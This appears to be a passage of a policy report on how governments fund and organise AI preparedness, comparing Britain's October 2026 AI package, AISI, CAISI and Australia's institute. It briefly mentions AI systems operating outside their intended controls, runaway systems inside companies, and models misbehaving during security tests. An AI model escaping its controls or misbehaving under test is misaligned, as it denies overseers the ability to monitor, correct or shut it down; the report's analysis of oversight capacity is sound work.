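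Transformative growth would change the scale of the choice governments face, but they would still have to make it. If the EU economy doubled in size and wages disappeared, the loss of wages would cost governments about 9 percentage points of value added at the tax rates in Bastani and colleagues' model. Keeping public services as they are would save about 11 points, because their share of the economy would halve and taxed private consumption would replace the lost share. Governments could still afford today's services, provided they could still tax the owners of capital.

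People who had lived on wages would also need an income. Their pay after income tax is now about a third of value added, which would be about a sixth of the doubled economy. To replace it and keep other spending growing with the economy, governments would have to raise the tax rate on capital from about 20 to 34 per cent. This rough calculation ignores investment and any effect of the higher tax on growth, but it suggests that if governments could tax very fast growth, the revenue could pay for both public services and incomes for the people AI put out of work.

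A boom would at first make the public finances look better, whatever ministers later chose, because budgets adjust slowly. If AI raised British growth sharply in 2027 and wages held up, revenue would rise while departments' spending limits stayed the same, and the OBR would report more headroom. Ministers would then have to judge how much of the extra revenue would last while every department was bidding for a share of it.

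## What governments have funded and built, and what has limited them

A government preparing for AI could be short of money, skilled staff, legal authority or ministers' attention, and each shortage should produce different signs. A government short of money turns down useful proposals because of their cost, while one short of staff struggles to spend its budget well. If it lacks legal authority, its experts find problems but can't make anyone fix them, and if ministers aren't paying attention, cheap and feasible work waits until something goes wrong. Recent decisions in Britain, the United States, Australia and Singapore give some evidence of which shortages matter most.

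### Britain's October 2026 package

The chancellor, John Healey, included an AI package in the Budget of 28 October 2026. Two days earlier, *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package* (Stan, 2026) had put its value at more than £600 million. Healey then announced a £40 million unit to deal with AI systems that operate outside their intended controls, and £24 million for cyber security in public services. *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026), a City AM article, put the new total at more than £700 million.

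| Item | Amount (£ million) |
|---|---|
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | 165 |
| AI Security Institute (AISI) | 120 |
| Centre to find weaknesses in critical computer systems | 70 |
| National Cyber Shield, which will use AI to defend against attacks | 60 |
| National Agentic Security Unit, for AI systems outside their intended controls | 40 |
| Cyber security for hospitals, schools and councils | 24 |
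| Sovereign AI Fund, which invests in British AI companies | 60 |
| Sovereign AI scheme for buying research and development | 60 |
| Local AI partnerships with mayoral authorities | 30 |
| AI Economics Institute | 23 over three years |
| Advanced Chip Design Academy | 18 |
| Research on how AI will change jobs and industry | 10 a year |

These items total £700 million if the research on jobs runs for three years. About two-thirds of the money, £479 million, is for security and testing models. Another £168 million supports British companies, chip design and local projects. Only £53 million is for studying AI's effects on the economy. None of the items pays for tax reform or supporting people who lose their jobs, although the research could help with both.

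HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists the largest items as lump sums without dates, so the package's annual cost is uncertain. If the government spent all £700 million this year, it would be 0.05 per cent of public spending. Spread evenly over the three years from 2027–28, it would be about 0.015 per cent a year.

In the same Budget, a £100 council tax rebate for homes in the lower bands in England costs £2.6 billion this year, nearly four times as much as the whole AI package.

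According to the OBR, the Budget provides an extra £742 million over six years for tax compliance and debt collection, about as much as it provides for the AI package. The OBR expects the Budget's measures in this area to raise £3.6 billion in 2031–32. It did not raise its forecast of potential output to account for the AI package, so the package is almost purely a cost in the official figures. Healey funded the package anyway, which shows that a chancellor can pay for benefits the OBR doesn't count when the sums are small.

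Healey also did this in a difficult year. Debt interest this year was £15 billion higher than the OBR had expected in March, an overshoot more than 20 times the size of the AI package. HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026) explains that the government used some headroom to absorb the higher interest costs and avoided broad tax rises. That Healey still funded the package suggests money is not the main obstacle to programmes of this size.

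Larger programmes would be harder to fund. Charles Jones suggests spending at least 1 per cent of GDP on reducing extinction risk, which would cost Britain about £31 billion a year. Nothing in the October Budget indicates that a chancellor could find that much money.

Lack of money also limits ordinary public services. The OBR calculates that higher inflation has cut the real value of departments' original spending limits by £7 billion a year, ten times the AI package. The new £24 million for cyber security has to cover hospitals, schools and councils. England has more than 20,000 state schools, so even if schools received all of it, each would get less than £1,200. That might pay for some training or a security check, but not for replacing an old computer network.

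The Treasury was more optimistic about AI than the OBR, whose forecast underpinned the Budget. Koopman reports that the Treasury cited estimates from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points to Britain's annual productivity growth over the next decade. The low end of that range is twice the 0.2 points the OBR assumed. Healey could cite the OECD estimates in support of the package, but only the OBR's figure counted towards headroom.

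### AISI's budget and record

AISI began in 2023 as the Frontier AI Taskforce and has become the British government's best-known source of expertise on advanced AI. The science department, DSIT, gave it £66 million for 2025–26. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported that the 2025 review allocated AISI £240 million, out of £2 billion for the government's wider AI plan. The £120 million in the October Budget raises that allocation by half. If both sums cover three years, AISI will have about £120 million a year, over 80 per cent more than in 2025–26.

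The 2025 review committed nearly three times as much to AI as the October Budget did. If the two commitments don't overlap and the government spreads the combined £2.7 billion over the four years to 2029–30, the money will make up less than 0.05 per cent of public spending in that period.

Cavanaugh and Singer (2026) describe AISI as the only body outside the United States to get early access to Anthropic's Mythos models, in *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. The UK government's *Security Minister's speech to CYBERUK* (2026) confirms that AISI tested Mythos. The minister said that in tests the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems, including serious ones that people and older tools had missed for more than 20 years. If officials learn about such flaws before a model's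 release, they have time to warn the organisations that run vulnerable systems.

AISI also brought together more than 100 experts to write the International AI Safety Report, with advice from a panel nominated by over 30 governments. Cavanaugh and Singer add that an industry of more than 12,500 people has developed around AISI to check whether AI systems are safe and reliable. AISI is probably only partly responsible for those jobs, because banks, hospitals and other customers would want such checks anyway.

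Anthropic gave AISI access although no law required it to. This suggests that expertise can partly make up for missing legal powers, since a company has a reason to share a model with people who can find problems it has missed. The government's intelligence may also have played a part. In the same speech, the minister said the government could offer classified intelligence about threats, which companies can't gather themselves. A country with equally good testers but weaker intelligence services might have had to wait for access.

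None of this measures how much harm AISI has prevented, because nobody can count the attacks that would have happened if companies had not fixed the flaws.

There are some signs that experienced people are scarce. Coleman and Lawrence note that the new head of the prime minister's AI Taskforce is Ollie Ilott, one of AISI's founding directors. Reusing staff makes sense when few people have the right experience, but a new body adds less expertise to a government if it recruits from an existing one. The October package also includes a centre in Manchester to train government specialists in AI and cyber security. Training them will take time, so the new cyber centre, the agentic security unit and AISI may well compete for the same recruits in the next year or two.

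### CAISI's $15 million

The US government spends much less on testing AI, although most of the leading companies are American. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, put CAISI's operating budget for the 2026 financial year at about $15 million. Congress provided up to $10 million of that, and the rest came from a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from a federal fund for modernising technology.

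The Institute for Progress estimated what the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would need to carry out its tasks in the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. It grouped the tasks, estimated the staff needed for each, and added the costs of computing, contractors and support. A fully equipped CAISI would cost $84 million a year, about the price of one F-35 fighter jet, and a limited version would cost $26 million a year. The limited version could run basic tests and write baseline standards, but would do little work with industry or other countries.

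Developing tests and standards would cost the most of IFP's four groups of tasks, at $24.6 million. Monitoring AI progress and running the tests would cost $13.7 million, sharing the results and working with companies and other governments $10.2 million, and bringing AI experts into government $3.5 million.

Before Anthropic released Mythos, the president had requested $27 million for CAISI for 2027, almost exactly the cost of the limited version. IFP wants Congress to provide more. It also supports the EPIC Act, which would create a foundation to let companies and charities help fund projects at CAISI and the rest of its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Supporters introduced the bill in the last Congress and had to reintroduce it in this one.

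CAISI is short of money. IFP estimates that one technical specialist costs about $350,000 a year, including overheads. At that rate, CAISI's whole budget would pay for 43 specialists and leave nothing for computing.

CAISI's small budget mostly reflects the priority US officials give it, rather than a lack of money. CAISI's parent agency has a research account of about $1.1 billion, and IFP estimates that managers can move roughly 70 per cent of it. Raising CAISI's budget from $15 million to $84 million would take about 9 per cent of the money they can move. Officials could pay for much of the increase without waiting for Congress, although the agency's laboratories would have to give up other work and their customers would object.

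Federal pay rules would soon limit what CAISI could do with a larger budget. IFP's estimate already assumes a typical salary at the top of the main pay scale. Senior researchers and team leaders would cost more, so CAISI would have to use special hiring powers to pay them.

IFP's account of the weeks after the release of Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also points to poor coordination. The White House hurriedly set up a task force, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chiefs to an impromptu meeting. Weeks after Mythos came out, the agency responsible for protecting America's critical infrastructure still couldn't use it, even though the UK's AISI had tested it before release.

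IFP presents this as a case for a bigger CAISI, and a larger team might have warned the rest of the government earlier. But it wouldn't have guaranteed the infrastructure agency access to Mythos. A senior official also had to decide in advance which agencies needed the most capable models and arrange their access.

### Australia's smaller institute

Australia announced an AI Safety Institute in November 2025 and gave it A$30 million over four years, or A$7.5 million a year. *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference*, an opinion article on the Australian public policy site Pearls and Irritations, proposes raising annual funding to as much as A$100 million. It calls the cost a "rounding error" in a national budget of A$735 billion.

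The budgets are easier to compare as amounts per million of government spending:

| Institute | Annual budget | Amount per million of government spending |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, 2025–26 | £66 million | £48 |
| AISI, if its later funding covers three years | £120 million | £80 |
| CAISI, 2026 | $15 million | $2 |
| CAISI, president's request for 2027 | $27 million | $4 |
| CAISI, fully equipped | $84 million | $12 |
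| Australian institute, current | A$7.5 million | A$10 |
| Australian institute, proposed | Up to A$100 million | Up to A$136 |

The British figures are shares of all public spending, while the others are shares of national budgets alone, so Britain's lead is slightly larger than it looks. IFP calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match Britain's share. Applying AISI's 2025–26 share of British public spending to US federal spending of about $7 trillion gives a figure closer to $340 million, which is still more than 20 times CAISI's funding.

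The Australian proposal is a larger share of government spending than Britain's because testing a model costs about the same in a small country as in a large one. Smaller countries that want their own full testing teams will always spend proportionally more, which is a good reason for them to share the work.

*Supercharging our AI Safety Institute* argues that AISI gets early access to new models because it has 16 times as much funding as the Australian institute. AISI, unlike the Australian institute, tested Mythos before release. Money probably helped, since companies gain little from giving a model to an institute that lacks the staff and computers to examine it. But AISI had been operating for nearly three years by then, while the Australian institute was still being set up, so it might not have tested Mythos before release even with A$100 million.

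The article also argues that companies that test and certify AI tend to set up in countries with strong institutes, so the money would help Australia build an industry. That may be true, but AISI is weak evidence for it, because Britain already had a large technology sector and several leading AI researchers.

If a specialist costs A$500,000 a year, including computing and office space, the present budget of Australia's institute would employ 15 people. That is too few to test models seriously and also advise the rest of the government, so the institute is short of money at its present size. A budget of A$100 million would employ 200, but finding that many qualified people in Australia could take years. It would be sensible to raise the budget in steps, as the institute hires people it thinks are good enough.

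### Three weeks without the leading models

The American export controls of June 2026 cut off AISI and ordinary British users from two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for three weeks. President Trump justified the controls on national security grounds. Anthropic only had to shut out foreigners, but it withdrew the models from everyone. Coleman and Lawrence say the United States has since moved to a de facto licensing system, in which foreigners need Washington's consent to use the most capable models.

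This is the clearest case of a government lacking authority. AISI had money, respected staff and a good relationship with Anthropic, but these could not keep the models available. A British testing law could not have overridden the American rules either.

The interruption seems to have been temporary, since in October 2026 Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* still described AISI as testing the most powerful models before release. Three weeks without access probably did little lasting damage. A longer gap could do much more, especially if a company released a new model in that time and criminals got hold of it before British officials had tested it.

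Part of the October package is meant to make Britain less dependent on foreign technology. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said the country must not rely entirely on technology built overseas. The Sovereign AI Fund, its procurement scheme and the chip academy together receive £138 million. The money could help some promising companies, but it won't give Britain a rival to Anthropic's best models within a few years.

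Another part of the package creates new dependence. The biosecurity initiative includes a £100 million laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats. OpenAI and Anthropic will support it with up to £200 million in credits for using their models, up to twice the government's own contribution. The credits are a good offer, but new American export controls could suddenly make them unusable. The government could reduce that risk by making sure the laboratory's most important work can also run on government-controlled models, even if those are less capable.

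Coleman and Lawrence think AISI's expertise could give Britain more influence over access. They suggest developing technology to check whether the United States and China were keeping to a future agreement to slow AI development. Each country would need a way to detect secret training, and both might value a trusted outsider that could provide it. The proposal depends on an agreement that doesn't exist, but the research would be cheap compared with building a national rival to the American companies.

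The British government could give itself more authority at home, but it is moving more slowly on law than on spending. Koopman reports that ministers will consult next year on who should be liable for cyber breaches and how to deal with insecure technology at its source. The new agentic security unit will have £40 million to monitor AI systems and respond to incidents. Its legal powers may matter as much as its budget, because spotting a runaway system inside a private company is of limited use if officials can't require the company to shut it down.

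### New bodies and ministers' attention

Britain has changed which ministers are responsible for AI twice in three years. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) took on the role in 2023 and lost it in 2026. On 8 June 2026, HM Treasury and DSIT launched a joint research body, the AI Economics Institute. Andy Burnham became prime minister on 20 July and broke up DSIT within days, so the institute lost one of the two departments that had set it up about six weeks after it opened.

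Much of DSIT's work went to an enlarged Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. Burnham also set up the AI Taskforce, chaired by Lord Vallance, a former government chief scientific adviser. He invited the minister, Narayan, to attend cabinet. In October the Cabinet Office and the business department jointly published Narayan's speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), so both now appear to have a part in AI policy.

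These changes brought AI policy closer to the prime minister, which should make it easier to settle disputes between departments. But officials also have to spend time moving budgets, contracts and staff, and for some months people in other departments may not know whom to ask about AI. It is too early to say whether the taskforce will do more than DSIT would have done with the same support from Burnham.

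The AI Economics Institute could fill some of the gaps in the evidence about AI and growth. According to its prospectus (AI Economics Institute, 2026), most current estimates focus on which tasks AI might be able to do. The institute plans to collect data on how deeply firms actually use AI, what happens to wages and jobs, and how income divides between workers and owners of capital. Departments across government would be able to follow the results on dashboards. The institute will also work with AISI, the Government Office for Science and the Bank of England on scenarios that include the public finances.

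The institute's £23 million comes to about £7.7 million a year, which is generous for economic research and more than 40 per cent above the OBR's annual budget of £5.4 million. The institute may find data harder to get than money. AI companies know how much British firms use their models and for what, but the institute says only that it will explore ways to obtain such information. It also doesn't set policy, so the Treasury could receive early warning of a fall in the labour share and not act on it.

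In Budget 2026, Singapore's government announced a National AI Council chaired by the prime minister, Lawrence Wong. Wong is also finance minister, so he can both settle a dispute between ministries and fund the decision, whereas in Britain Vallance would have to persuade both Burnham and Healey.

One weakness of Singapore's arrangement is that it relies on the prime minister, who has little time to spare. If Wong is busy with a crisis, decisions that a junior minister could have made may wait for the next meeting. The arrangement may also work better in a small state with one dominant party than in a country where power changes hands often. The council is too new to show whether it produces better decisions.

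Incidents often draw ministers' attention. Hürriyet Daily News reports that security incidents during tests of OpenAI and Anthropic models had increased pressure on governments in the months before the British Budget. Stan points to a more recent case, the security flaws known as PHP2Shell, which forced government websites across Europe offline in the week before the AI package appeared. That same week, Narayan told the BBC that AI tools had found 500 previously unknown flaws in public-sector systems.

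The PHP2Shell flaws probably didn't cause the package. The Treasury sent the OBR its final decisions on 20 October, in the same week or just before it, and officials would have needed longer than that to design £130 million of cyber programmes. The government had also announced other defences against AI risks on 12 October, in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). The earlier incidents are a more plausible influence, although officials could have been planning the programmes before those too.

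The package fits the idea that governments fund visible dangers first. It gives a combined £194 million to cyber security and the agentic unit, and people have already seen AI find software flaws and misbehave in tests. The £165 million for biosecurity is harder to explain this way, since it prepares for attacks that mostly haven't happened. Mass unemployment caused by AI hasn't happened either, and it could cost the government far more than the whole package. So far ministers have paid for research into it, but not for the changes to the benefits system that would take years.
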